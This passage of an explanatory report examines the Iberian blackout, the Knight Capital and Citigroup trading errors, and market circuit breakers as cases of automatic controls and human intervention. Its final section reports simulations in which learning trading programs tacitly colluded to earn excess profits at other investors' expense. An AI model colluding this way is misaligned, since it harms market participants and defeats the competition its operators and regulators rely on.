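The operators' best opportunities came much earlier. On the evening of 27 April, a generator in Andalusia that was due to help control voltage became unavailable, and another unit replaced it overnight. In the morning, the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, assessed the grid and concluded that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day, according to Gouverneur. EPRI says the number of large generators available to control voltage was then the lowest of 2025.

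Operators could also have started more plants during the morning. At one point the voltage changed by about 45 kilovolts in five minutes, which caused some large customers to disconnect. Gas-fired plants start too slowly to have helped immediately, but many hydroelectric units start quickly. EPRI finds no explanation in the public reports for why operators did not bring these units back online.

Operators had a last opportunity to intervene in the ten minutes between the end of the second oscillation and the final rise in voltage. They could have reconnected some of the reactors, but they had no obvious reason to, because the voltage was within limits and the oscillations had ended. Reconnecting too many would also have risked low voltage if the oscillations had returned.

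A better trigger would have been the amount of reactive power the grid could still absorb. The panel wants operators to see this reserve in real time. When it is low, they can start a plant while the voltage still looks normal. According to Enlit, the final report makes the similar point that signs of a weakened grid can prompt operators to act before the next incident.

### Why the automatic defences failed

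The load-shedding systems in Spain and Portugal worked as designed, but their designers had mainly prepared for a shortage of generation, in which frequency falls and disconnecting customers restores the balance between supply and demand. On 28 April, frequency fell only after high voltage had caused generators to disconnect.

If a 500-megawatt plant disconnects and load shedding then cuts off 500 megawatts of customers, supply and demand match again and the frequency stops falling. But the plant and the customers are no longer absorbing reactive power, and the grid's lines are more lightly loaded, so the voltage rises further. EPRI therefore thinks load shedding may have made the overvoltage worse. Cutting off a district can also disconnect its solar panels, which removes generation the grid needs.

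The plants' own protection systems also contributed to the blackout. Disconnecting at high voltage protects a plant's equipment, so it is a reasonable fallback for the plant, but it was a hazard to the grid, much as a stopped robotaxi was to the ambulance behind it. Some plants disconnected instantly, although a short delay might have let a brief voltage spike pass.

In the final seconds, the direct-current link to France kept exporting power while Spain was losing its generators, because operators had earlier set the link to a fixed flow to help damp the oscillations.

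The panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Some commentators blamed a lack of inertia, the tendency of heavy rotating machines to resist changes in frequency, but the simulations showed that more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of the European grid. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) also rejects the claim that too much renewable energy caused the collapse, though the rules and settings Spain required renewable plants to follow did contribute.

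Automatic switching of reactors could have acted much faster than people. EPRI reports that France uses it on about half of its reactors and similar equipment. In Sweden in 2022, a seven-second fault led 35 devices to switch automatically in quick succession, which helped prevent a collapse. That event began with a fault, so it shows that such devices can act quickly enough, but not that they would have prevented the Spanish blackout. The devices also need careful design, because too many switching at once can push the voltage too far the other way.

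### Three accounts of responsibility

The panel found many interacting causes and did not assign blame. Three other accounts emphasize different parts of the same chain.

The Spanish government's report of June 2025 names three main factors, according to Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*: too little capacity to control voltage, the oscillations, and "apparently improper" disconnections of power plants. The report also rules out a cyberattack. The panel's findings broadly support the three factors, which divide responsibility between the grid operator and the generators.

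Red Eléctrica (2025) attributes the blackout to a series of circumstances that went far beyond the N-1 criterion, the rule that a grid must survive the loss of any single element. Some evidence supports this. Several groups of plants disconnected within seconds, and the panel found that many had protection settings that differed from the rules. Several large conventional generators also supplied less reactive power than required too often. But Red Eléctrica's argument is weaker if the first loss, a 355-megawatt trip, helped cause the others, because a grid that a single trip can bring down arguably fails the N-1 criterion. The voltage was already rising, however, and the later trips might have happened anyway.

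EPRI's review, which the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, presents the generators' side. It points to the small number of plants controlling voltage and questions whether the panel's reactive power targets allowed for the limits of nuclear plants. It also describes recordings, supplied by Endesa, in which Red Eléctrica's staff acknowledged a shortage of voltage-controlling plants in the south and said the market's order of dispatch made it hard to get more. If the recordings are representative, the operators understood the problem but may not have felt free to pay for more plants. EPRI wrote the review before the final report and says it does not assign blame.

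These accounts are largely compatible. Too few plants were controlling voltage, some of them did less than they should have, and other plants disconnected too soon. The panel's account is the best guide to how these faults interacted, although the panel included one Red Eléctrica employee and three from the Spanish regulator, and it had trouble getting good data from several Spanish companies.

### Changes since the blackout

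Spain changed its rules on 12 June 2025 to let renewable plants help control voltage, which the law had not previously allowed. Industry associations said after the factual report that the new procedure was not yet fully in effect, according to Strategic Energy. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* describes several other measures the government had taken by March 2026.

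The panel made 23 recommendations, 13 of them directly linked to the causes of the blackout. It wants grid operators to automate shunt reactors, check generators' protection settings and redesign defence plans to detect fast changes in voltage. It also wants generators to control voltage directly wherever possible. The technology already exists, but the recommendations are voluntary and the panel has no mandate to monitor whether they are carried out. Power Magazine notes that the causes closely resembled those of a 2024 incident in south-east Europe, and that the panel revised two recommendations from the inquiry into that incident to cover rapid overvoltage.

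Automatic voltage control would fix the weakness that the Iberian blackout exposed, but each automatic defence protects only against the failures its designers planned for. In Sri Lanka in February 2025, a long fault lowered the voltage and caused solar installations to disconnect, leaving 22 million people without power. A defence against high voltage would not have helped. In Brazil in 2023, operators did not see the danger because models of wind and solar plants were inaccurate. A single line then failed, and about 30 million people lost power.

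People are more useful for finding such gaps beforehand. The panel recommends that grid operators investigate every unexpected generator disconnection, even on an ordinary day. On 22 April, the voltage passed 440 kilovolts in places and caused some companies connected to the main grid to disconnect. Engineers had six days before the blackout to find out why. EPRI knows of no comprehensive published report on the 22 April event.

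## Knight Capital and Citigroup: stopping a faulty trading order

Unlike the operators of a collapsing power grid, trading staff can pause the system at any moment by disconnecting the program from the market. Knight Capital, an American brokerage, still took about 45 minutes to stop a faulty program on 1 August 2012, and the unwanted trades cost it more than $460 million. On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order to sell $444 billion. Automatic limits blocked most of the order, but the bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest.

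### Knight's eighth server

Knight's order router, SMARS, received "parent" orders from the company's other systems and sent out smaller "child" orders until it had bought or sold the full amount. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the failure to Power Peg, an old function in this router.

Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. The function used a counter to determine when a parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg, which then had no way of stopping. In July 2012 the company wrote code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. The new code reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once switched Power Peg on.

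Knight began installing the new code on 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers, nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that referred to SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so staff had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before it could do harm. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

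After the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg on 212 small retail orders and kept sending child orders long after it had filled them. In 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totalling 397 million shares, or about 1.9 million for each retail order.

As soon as the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but nothing connected that limit to the router. The monitoring screen did not display limits or raise alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

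Knight had no procedure for such an incident. Its technology team searched for the cause while SMARS continued to trade. At one point the team took the often sensible step of undoing a recent change, and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Orders were still arriving with the reused flag, which, without the new code, activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had bought about $3.5 billion of 80 stocks and sold short about $3.15 billion of 74 others. It paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. According to the SEC (2013), the case was the first enforcement action under its market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders to exchanges.

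### Citigroup's misplaced 58 million

A Citigroup client wanted to sell futures on a world share index, and the trader planned to begin hedging, or offsetting the bank's risk from the deal, by selling $58 million of European shares. The order screen accepted either a dollar value or a number of index units. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the trader typed 58 million into the field for units, each of which was worth about $7,684.

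The trader checked the order's size before continuing, but looked at a field that was wrong that morning. An outside data feed had failed, so the software used a price of −1 and showed a value of −58,000,000, which looked right for a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the screen showed the true total.

| What happened to the basket | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by the trader | 349 | $444bn |
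| Stopped by hard blocks at entry | 58 | $248bn |
| Not accepted by the trading system | 7 | $7bn |
| Suspended by automatic controls during trading | 242 | $163bn |
| Still free to trade at cancellation | 42 | $24.6bn |
| Sold | Parts of 283 | $1.4bn |

A hard block is a limit that the trader cannot override. Orders that passed the hard blocks went to an algorithm that spreads sales over the day to match the usual pattern of trading. This slowed the damage, and in just under 14 minutes the algorithm sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received. Even so, an index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales.

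Two teams should have noticed the error. The team that normally watched these orders was on scheduled leave and had handed over to another desk at 08:48, eight minutes before the error. The covering desk received 284 alerts within six seconds, one for each oversized order, and escalated none of them. Its staff were answering clients' questions about the falling market, and calling other desks and reading the news to find out the cause. This is correlated demand on a small scale, because the error they needed to catch was also creating the other work that occupied them.

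The second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises Britain's large banks. The team sent an email about the problem at 09:31, some 20 minutes after it had ended.

The trader found the mistake almost by accident at 09:07, while checking that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. Cancelling the order took several attempts and another three and a half minutes. The bank lost $48 million, and the two regulators later fined it about £61.6 million in total.

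### Hard blocks and confirmation pop-ups

The trader had two chances to cancel before any shares were sold. The first was a pop-up listing 711 warnings, of which 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft blocks, which a trader may override. It displayed 18 lines at a time, so reading them all would have taken 40 screens. The warning about the basket's total size was at the bottom, and because of the failed data feed, it showed only that the total could not be found. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling down.

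The regulators rightly criticize this design, but it doesn't fully explain the error. The second pop-up asked for final confirmation and clearly showed a total of about $196 billion, nearly 3,400 times the intended amount, and the trader clicked "OK". A person who has just checked an order and found it correct may treat a confirmation box as a formality. As with the remote agent's answer about the Austin school bus, one wrong human response allowed an action that the machine had paused.

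The hard blocks stopped 56% of the basket's value without depending on the trader's attention. But they limited the value of each stock to $2 billion, not the total value of the basket, so a basket of 349 stocks could reach $698 billion without triggering them. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total since 2013, but the London desk had none. The FCA says such a block would have prevented the incident.

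That is probably right, although the soft block that checked the same total could not calculate it that morning. A hard block would need either a second source for the total or a rule to reject any basket it cannot value. Other Citigroup software had the correct total, so a second source was available.

A hard block alone isn't enough either, because it has to be set above the largest order the desk might legitimately place. London's new limit, introduced 11 days after the error, is $4 billion, so it wouldn't stop a trader who typed $580 million instead of $58 million. Only a soft block, set much lower, could flag that order, and catching mistakes of that size still depends partly on the trader's attention.

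Soft blocks can require more of that attention. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's markets regulator, recommends that traders have to take an active step to override one, such as re-entering the order's details. But a trader who retyped 58 million in the same wrong field would repeat the mistake. If the trader instead had to enter the total in dollars, the software could compare it with its own figure and find that $58 million did not match $444 billion.

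### From order limits to the kill switch

Firms arrange their controls in layers, from checks on a single order to a switch that cancels all orders. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6, sets out the EU's requirements for firms that trade by algorithm, and Britain has kept a version of it.

| Control | What RTS 6 requires | Response time |
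|---|---|---|
| Order limits | Stop orders with abnormal prices, values or volumes | Before the order reaches the order book |
| Credit and risk limits | Block or cancel orders that endanger the firm's own risk thresholds | Automatic, no time stated |
| Throttles | Cap the number of messages, and disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions | Automatic, until a designated person re-enables it |
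| Real-time alerts | Warn staff of unexpected trading | Within five seconds of the event |
| Kill switch | Cancel any or all unexecuted orders | "Immediately" |

An order limit checks one order at a time, so it is good at catching typing errors but poor at detecting a loop. Each of Knight's child orders could have been ordinary. Knight had a price limit of this kind, which rejected orders more than 9.5% away from the market price, but it did not apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened.

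Credit and risk limits apply to the combined total of orders. They would have worked at Knight if the company had connected its $2 million limit to the router. RTS 6 requires firms to count every order as soon as they send it, but Knight's limits left out orders that had not yet traded. A limit that counts only completed trades can't stop orders that are still on their way to the exchange.

Throttles are the most direct defence against a loop because they count repetitions and don't require judging whether an order is sensible. On average, each of Knight's faulty orders produced about seven trades a second over the 45 minutes. A limit of 100 trades per parent order would have stopped a typical one in about 14 seconds. In its briefing, ESMA asks for a related check that Knight lacked, which compares the running total of child orders with the size of the parent.

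These first three controls act without a person. The next one alerts staff, but RTS 6 sets a fixed time limit only for the software, which must raise an alert within five seconds. Staff must respond "as soon as possible". Citigroup's 284 alerts appeared almost at once, and the orders then traded for nearly 14 minutes. RTS 6 also requires monitoring by both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk team independent of that trader, and although Citigroup had both, only the trader noticed the problem.

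The kill switch comes last. RTS 6 requires firms to have one, but defines it only as the ability to cancel orders that have not yet traded. At Knight, cancelling orders would have had little effect by itself, because SMARS would have sent new ones immediately. The regulation deals separately with shutting down the algorithm. A useful switch has to cancel orders and shut down the algorithm, and staff need to know when to use it. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff lacked clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

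America's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, is less detailed. According to the SEC's summary, brokers must have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds. Brokers must review these controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule. The summary gives no response times. Knight had been subject to the rule for more than a year before its loss.

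### What supervisors found

Reviews since then suggest that most firms now have the basic controls. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money and found the pre-trade controls adequate at all ten. Many ran the checks on an internal server, so that an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm.

The weaknesses were in the organization around the controls. In some cases, nobody was clearly responsible for them. Some compliance staff did not understand how the controls worked, and some firms had no formal written procedure for releasing new algorithms. Knight's loss began with a gap of this kind. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) reports that the regulator asked two firms for attestations, which it uses to make sure a firm progresses towards meeting the requirements.

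ESMA's non-binding briefing describes a 2024 review by national regulators, which followed a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, presumably the one on the day of Citigroup's error. Most firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading, but practices often differed and were "not always robust". ESMA now specifies that a block is not a hard block if a trader or trading desk can override it, and that traders must not split orders to avoid a hard block. It also wants repeated soft blocks to alert monitoring staff.

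The EU AI Act does not currently class algorithmic trading with AI as high-risk, so the Act's Article 14 on human oversight does not apply to it and RTS 6 remains the main constraint. ESMA warns that many small recalibrations of a model could add up to a large, untested change in behaviour.

The FCA based its encouraging finding on pre-trade controls largely on the firms' self-assessments, supporting documents and meetings. Knight had also assessed itself in 2011. Its staff listed the existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that the company complied with Rule 15c3-5, but they did not ask what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Later that year, leftover test data caused a loss of nearly $7.5 million at another Knight desk, and the company fixed that system without looking for similar dangers elsewhere.

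Citigroup's auditors reached a similarly reassuring figure in 2018, when they tested 19 controls in the business that later made the error and rated their overall effectiveness at 79%. Such a score is little help in identifying missing controls, and it doesn't show whether a limit stays where the firm set it. The PRA found that between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders changed a maximum order value in one system 985 times without the required approval, so the limit was in practice a soft block.

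Citigroup tested its systems one at a time and did not test the flow of orders between them. An independent review ordered by the PRA criticized this, because testing each system alone may miss a gap between two of them. A better test would send deliberately faulty orders through a copy of the whole system and record which control stops each one and how long it takes.

### How much a delay costs

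The loss from a faulty program depends on how fast it trades, how bad its prices are and how long it takes someone to stop it:

loss = trading rate × price error × reaction time.

The price error is the average amount lost per dollar traded. Citigroup sold about $100 million a minute and lost about 3.4 cents on each dollar. A hard limit on the total traded caps the first and third terms together:

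loss = price error × the smaller of (trading rate × reaction time) and the hard limit.

The table uses Citigroup's rate and price error, with an assumed limit of $200 million.

| Time until trading stops | Amount traded, no limit | Loss, no limit | Loss, $200m limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | $8.3m | $0.3m | $0.3m |
| 1 minute | $100m | $3.4m | $3.4m |
| 5 minutes | $500m | $17m | $6.8m |
| 14 minutes | $1.4bn | $48m | $6.8m |

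The program reaches the limit after two minutes, and after that a slower human response doesn't increase the trading loss. With a limit of $4 billion, the loss would be capped at $136 million, almost three times what Citigroup actually lost. The bank's new limit helps mainly by rejecting an enormous basket outright, and gives much less protection against an order just below the limit.

Knight's program was faster, adding an average of about $2.5 million in unwanted positions every second, so it would have reached the $2 million account limit in less than one second. At Knight's average loss of about 7 cents per dollar, a working limit would have reduced the loss from $460 million to roughly $140,000. If the limit had relied on figures ten seconds old, the loss would have been about $1.8 million. No person could have matched either result. Each minute that the technology team spent looking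 for the cause cost the company about $10 million on average.

The formula treats the price error as constant, so it underestimates the loss when reactions are slow. A large order pushes the price against the firm that sends it. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%. If the price error grows in proportion to the amount traded, doubling the reaction time quadruples the loss.

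### What a stop leaves behind

A hard limit can guarantee a ceiling on the orders a firm sends, provided that every order passes through the check and the check counts it immediately. The limit works even when no one knows what has gone wrong, as does the F-16's collision-avoidance software.

After the control acts, the F-16 is clear of the ground, but a firm that has used its kill switch still has the positions from trades it has already made. Knight's purchases and short sales were almost equal in value, which offered some protection against a general rise or fall in the market. But they were in different stocks, and the company still had billions of dollars at risk on each side. Quickly closing such positions moves prices again, and an exchange-wide halt would prevent the firm from closing them at all.

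Stopping correct orders can be dangerous too. Suppose a bank has bought $100 million of shares from a client and is selling the same amount in the market to remove the risk. If someone uses the kill switch after the bank has sold $40 million, it still owns $60 million of shares it did not mean to keep. A 2% fall in price would then cost it $1.2 million, although none of its orders was faulty.

Citigroup had a similar failure in May 2018. A client wanted to move about 3.5 million shares from another bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell the same number at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff noticed the rejected purchase, split it and resubmitted orders for 2 million shares in time for the closing auction, but they did not notice the rejected sale until after the auction. The purchase drove up the closing price because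 there was no sale to balance it. The price fell back the next morning, and the bank lost $2.7 million. The exchange's limit had worked as intended on each order, but the monitoring software did not show that the two orders were linked.

RTS 6 addresses part of this problem. Firms must have a policy for using the kill switch, a way to manage the positions that remain and a means of shutting down without disrupting the market. They must test these arrangements every year. They must also be able to trace each order to the algorithm and the trader or client behind it, so that they can stop one faulty program while other programs continue hedging. The regulation sets no deadline for returning to a safe position, and a general one would not be sensible. A small holding in a heavily traded share may take seconds to sell, while selling billions of dollars' worth of shares in a hurry could cost more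 than holding them overnight.

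## Automatic trading halts in stock markets

On 6 May 2010, the main American share indexes had already lost more than 4% when they fell another 5% to 6% within minutes. They recovered almost as quickly after an exchange paused trading in a single futures contract for five seconds. A halt by an exchange stops everyone from trading, whereas Citigroup's limits could block only the bank's own orders. A circuit breaker imposes such a halt automatically, without anyone's approval, when prices move by an amount that people chose in advance.

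American exchanges created their first circuit breakers after the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987, according to *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). *Critical Market Crashes* gives the usual argument for them, that a halt lets brokers ask clients for new instructions or more cash to cover losses. It also notes that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers in 1987 and still suffered some of the largest losses. A halt only postpones the fall if people still want to sell when it ends.

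### Five seconds in May 2010

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, investigated the crash with the SEC. Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the summary of their report, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It finished in 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of this size, with people handling part of it, had taken the company more than five hours.

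Volume was a poor measure of how much selling the market could absorb. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, such a program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts among themselves and the volume doubles, the program sells 1,800, although no new buyer has appeared. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell very fast, traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, found that the market's short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund was selling. The rest had to go to longer-term buyers, who were not arriving fast enough.

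At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in the contract. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that the software does this when a cascade of automatic orders would move the price by more than six index points, about 0.6% at the time. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place until an auction set a reopening price.

The pause gave buyers time to arrive. Suppose people want to sell 3,000 contracts now, but there are buyers for only 500, and buyers for the other 2,500 will arrive over the next five seconds. In continuous trading, selling those 2,500 contracts pushes the price down before the buyers arrive. An auction five seconds later can match all 3,000 at one price.

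CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with the rally that followed. The company has an interest in that conclusion, and a single event cannot prove it. But the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51 while prices were rising rapidly, so the recovery did not depend on the fund stopping. The regulators, quoted in Misunderstood Finance (2010), also concluded that a pause can give traders time to rethink and algorithms time to reset. Five seconds is too short for most people to assess a crash, so automated traders probably used the pause more than people did. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news.

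Individual shares continued to fall. Many firms' trading programs had shut down automatically so that staff could check what was happening. This protected each firm but removed buyers from the market. Staff had to work out whether the prices were real and whether the exchanges would cancel trades. Some traded by hand, but could follow only a few securities because volume had risen nearly tenfold. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their level at 2:40, some at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled them. Most prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m. This recovery took people roughly 15 minutes, whereas the futures market had begun to recover in five seconds.

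The market-wide circuit breaker was not triggered because it required a 10% fall in the Dow, which lost about 9%. Even a 10% fall would not have halted trading, because the rules allowed no halt at that level after 2:30 p.m., and the fund began to sell at 2:32.

### The current American rules

The exchanges rewrote the market-wide rules in 2012. The trigger is now the fall in the S&P 500 since the previous day's close.

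| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Closed for the day | Closed for the day |

Each 15-minute halt can happen only once a day. Newsquawk's *US Equity Market Circuit Breakers* lists the same levels for share-index futures in 2025. According to CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the overnight rules for S&P 500 futures also include a two-minute pause after a move of more than 3.5% within an hour.

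A plan called Limit Up-Limit Down sets price bands for individual shares. For most large companies, the band is 5% above and below the average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $100, nobody can trade the share below $95 or above $105. If the price stays at either limit for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

A price band catches sudden moves but misses slow ones, because the average follows the price. A share that loses 0.5% every minute stays well inside a 5% band but is down 26% after an hour. The market-wide breaker measures from a fixed point, so it would catch a slow fall in the whole index, but not one that affected only a few companies.

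The market-wide rule also depends on the value of one index. S&P Dow Jones Indices calculates the index in three data centres, but in 2021 the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group still considered it a single point of failure because no other organization calculated it. The company said it intended to arrange for another organization to do so.

### When halts disrupted the funds, August 2015

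The price bands had their first severe test on Monday 24 August 2015. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) reports that the most heavily traded fund tracking the S&P 500 had fallen more than 5% before the market opened. S&P 500 futures had reached their 5% limit and could fall no further.

Trading in individual securities was paused 1,278 times on August 24, 2015, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these pauses, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of assets and trade like a share. The other 220 were in company shares and other securities. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, count only ETFs and find that 302 of 1,569, or 19%, were paused at least once.

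Arbitrage keeps a fund's price close to the value of its holdings. If the fund trades for less than its holdings are worth, a dealer buys the fund and sells the holdings, which closes the gap. The dealer needs to know what the holdings are worth and be able to sell them. That morning, nearly half of the shares held by such funds did not start trading at the opening of the New York Stock Exchange. Suppose half of a $100 fund's holdings have not opened, and a dealer fears that this half has lost 20% of its value. The fund may then be worth only $90, so the dealer will not pay much more than that, and the low price may trigger a pause in the fund's trading.

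Late openings do not fully explain the volatility. A large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 was extremely volatile even though all Nasdaq-listed shares opened on schedule. Shares were also falling steeply. The TRADE quotes the SEC's finding that in the first 15 minutes more than 20% of S&P 500 companies hit lows at least 10% below Friday's close.

The pauses also slowed the recovery. BlackRock (2015), a large manager of such funds, counts 773 pauses on the way up and 505 on the way down. A symmetrical band pauses trading during a rebound from a false price just as it does during a crash, so trading in a fund could pause repeatedly while its price returned to a sensible level.

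The market-wide breaker did not trigger, and the index it relies on may have understated the fall. An index that uses prices from each share's home exchange can do this when many shares have not yet started trading there. After that day, S&P changed its calculation to use prices from all exchanges.

### Four market-wide halts in March 2020

The market-wide breaker had fired on only one day, in 1997, before the pandemic triggered it four times in eight trading days.

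| Date in 2020 | Time of the 7% halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group found that the mechanism worked as intended. Trading halted in good time in all of the more than 9,000 listed shares and funds, and every S&P 500 company was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm.

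The evidence that the halts calmed trading is weaker than the evidence that the halt mechanism worked. The group's summary says volatility settled at levels similar to those of January 2020, but its detailed results show this mainly for funds. The volatility of other securities fell only to about the level of the other turbulent days that spring. The group could not observe how those four days would have gone without a halt, and its members were judging their own rules.

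*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change after a halt with the change in a comparison group. It finds that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after trading resumed. But trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen the most. This suggests that the halts brought in buyers but made trading less stable when it resumed.

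The index fell further after all four halts, unlike the futures price after the pause in May 2010. The 2010 crash came largely from a temporary shortage of buyers, which a pause can fix. In March 2020 investors were reacting to a pandemic, which a pause could not make less serious. A halt can still help people absorb such news, but it then has to be judged by whether trading is orderly, even at lower prices.

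One part of the system was manual. Staff at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted its futures when they heard the announcement on a conference call. This took about a minute each time, during which traders bought and sold roughly 4,400 contracts. On 16 March the S&P 500 crossed the threshold one second after the opening, but staff were already on the call because overnight trading had led them to expect a halt. They might not be on the call if the market crashed unexpectedly at the opening.

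On three of the four mornings, the futures had also hit their 5% limit overnight, so nobody could tell whether shares were likely to open 5% or 10% lower. The exchange has since widened the limit to 7% and now reopens its futures five minutes before shares resume trading, so that investors have a futures price to refer to.

### Does a halt attract the price towards it?

A circuit breaker may help cause the price move that triggers it. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) model this "magnet effect" mathematically in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. In their model, volatility and trading rise sharply as the price nears the threshold, which makes a halt more likely.

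Investors who have borrowed have an especially clear incentive to sell before a halt begins. Suppose an investor holds $100 of shares, bought with $20 of her own money and an $80 loan. After a 7% fall, the shares are worth $93 and she would have $13 left after repaying the loan, so another 14% fall would wipe her out. While the market is open, she can sell a little at a time as prices drop, but she cannot sell during a halt.

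A small calculation shows how much this could matter. If prices move randomly with no trend, the chance that they reach a threshold at distance d within a given time is

2 × Φ(−d/s),

where s is the standard deviation of the price change over that time and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the index is down 6%, one percentage point from a halt, and s for the next hour is 1%. The chance of a halt within the hour is 32%. If fear of the halt doubles s to 2%, the chance rises to 62%, without any bad news.

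China's experience fits the theory. According to MIT Sloan, a 5% breaker there halted trading on two of its first four days, in January 2016, before the authorities abolished it. The American halts of 27 October 1997 were similar. Trading stopped for half an hour after the market fell about 4.5%. Twenty-four minutes after trading resumed, the fall reached a second threshold, near 7%, which closed the market for the day. The exchanges later suspected that the closely spaced thresholds and the threat of closure had added to the selling.

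The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group saw no magnet effect in March 2020, arguing that the index kept falling after each halt and settled at a level unrelated to the 7% threshold. This is weak evidence against the model, which concerns the minutes before a halt rather than where prices settle afterwards. A better example from the group is 11 March, when the index fell 6.07% but did not go on to trigger a halt.

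More direct evidence comes from researchers at WFE, the exchanges' industry association, who examined trading just before the four halts. They found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive orders rather than rush to sell. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, however, thought the falls seemed to accelerate towards the threshold. Both could be true, because prices can drop quickly when buyers withdraw, even if nobody is selling aggressively.

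The model and the March evidence may not conflict. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, after most of the fall had happened overnight, so investors had little time to sell in anticipation. The market approached the threshold gradually only on 18 March. Investors also had less to fear from being caught in a 15-minute halt than from a closure for the rest of the day. The effect could be stronger near the 20% threshold, but no market fall has yet tested this, and the working group drew no conclusion about it.

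Even if the magnet effect is real, it does not settle whether markets should have circuit breakers. According to an earlier abstract of the paper by Chen and colleagues, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), a breaker can make investors better or worse off overall. It does more harm when they trade mainly to share risk and more good when they speculate irrationally. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds in a separate model that tying the halt to volatility instead of a price level reduces the magnet effect, perhaps because investors no longer have a fixed price to sell ahead of.

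### Learning programs and collusion

Large price moves trigger a halt, but programs that learn to trade could also harm other investors by keeping prices from moving enough. The economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji demonstrated this in simulations published as a working paper in 2025. Their programs used reinforcement learning, trying different trades and gradually favouring those that had earned the most. Although the programs could not communicate and had no instruction to cooperate, they learned to trade cautiously on their information about an asset's true value and made higher profits than competition would have allowed.

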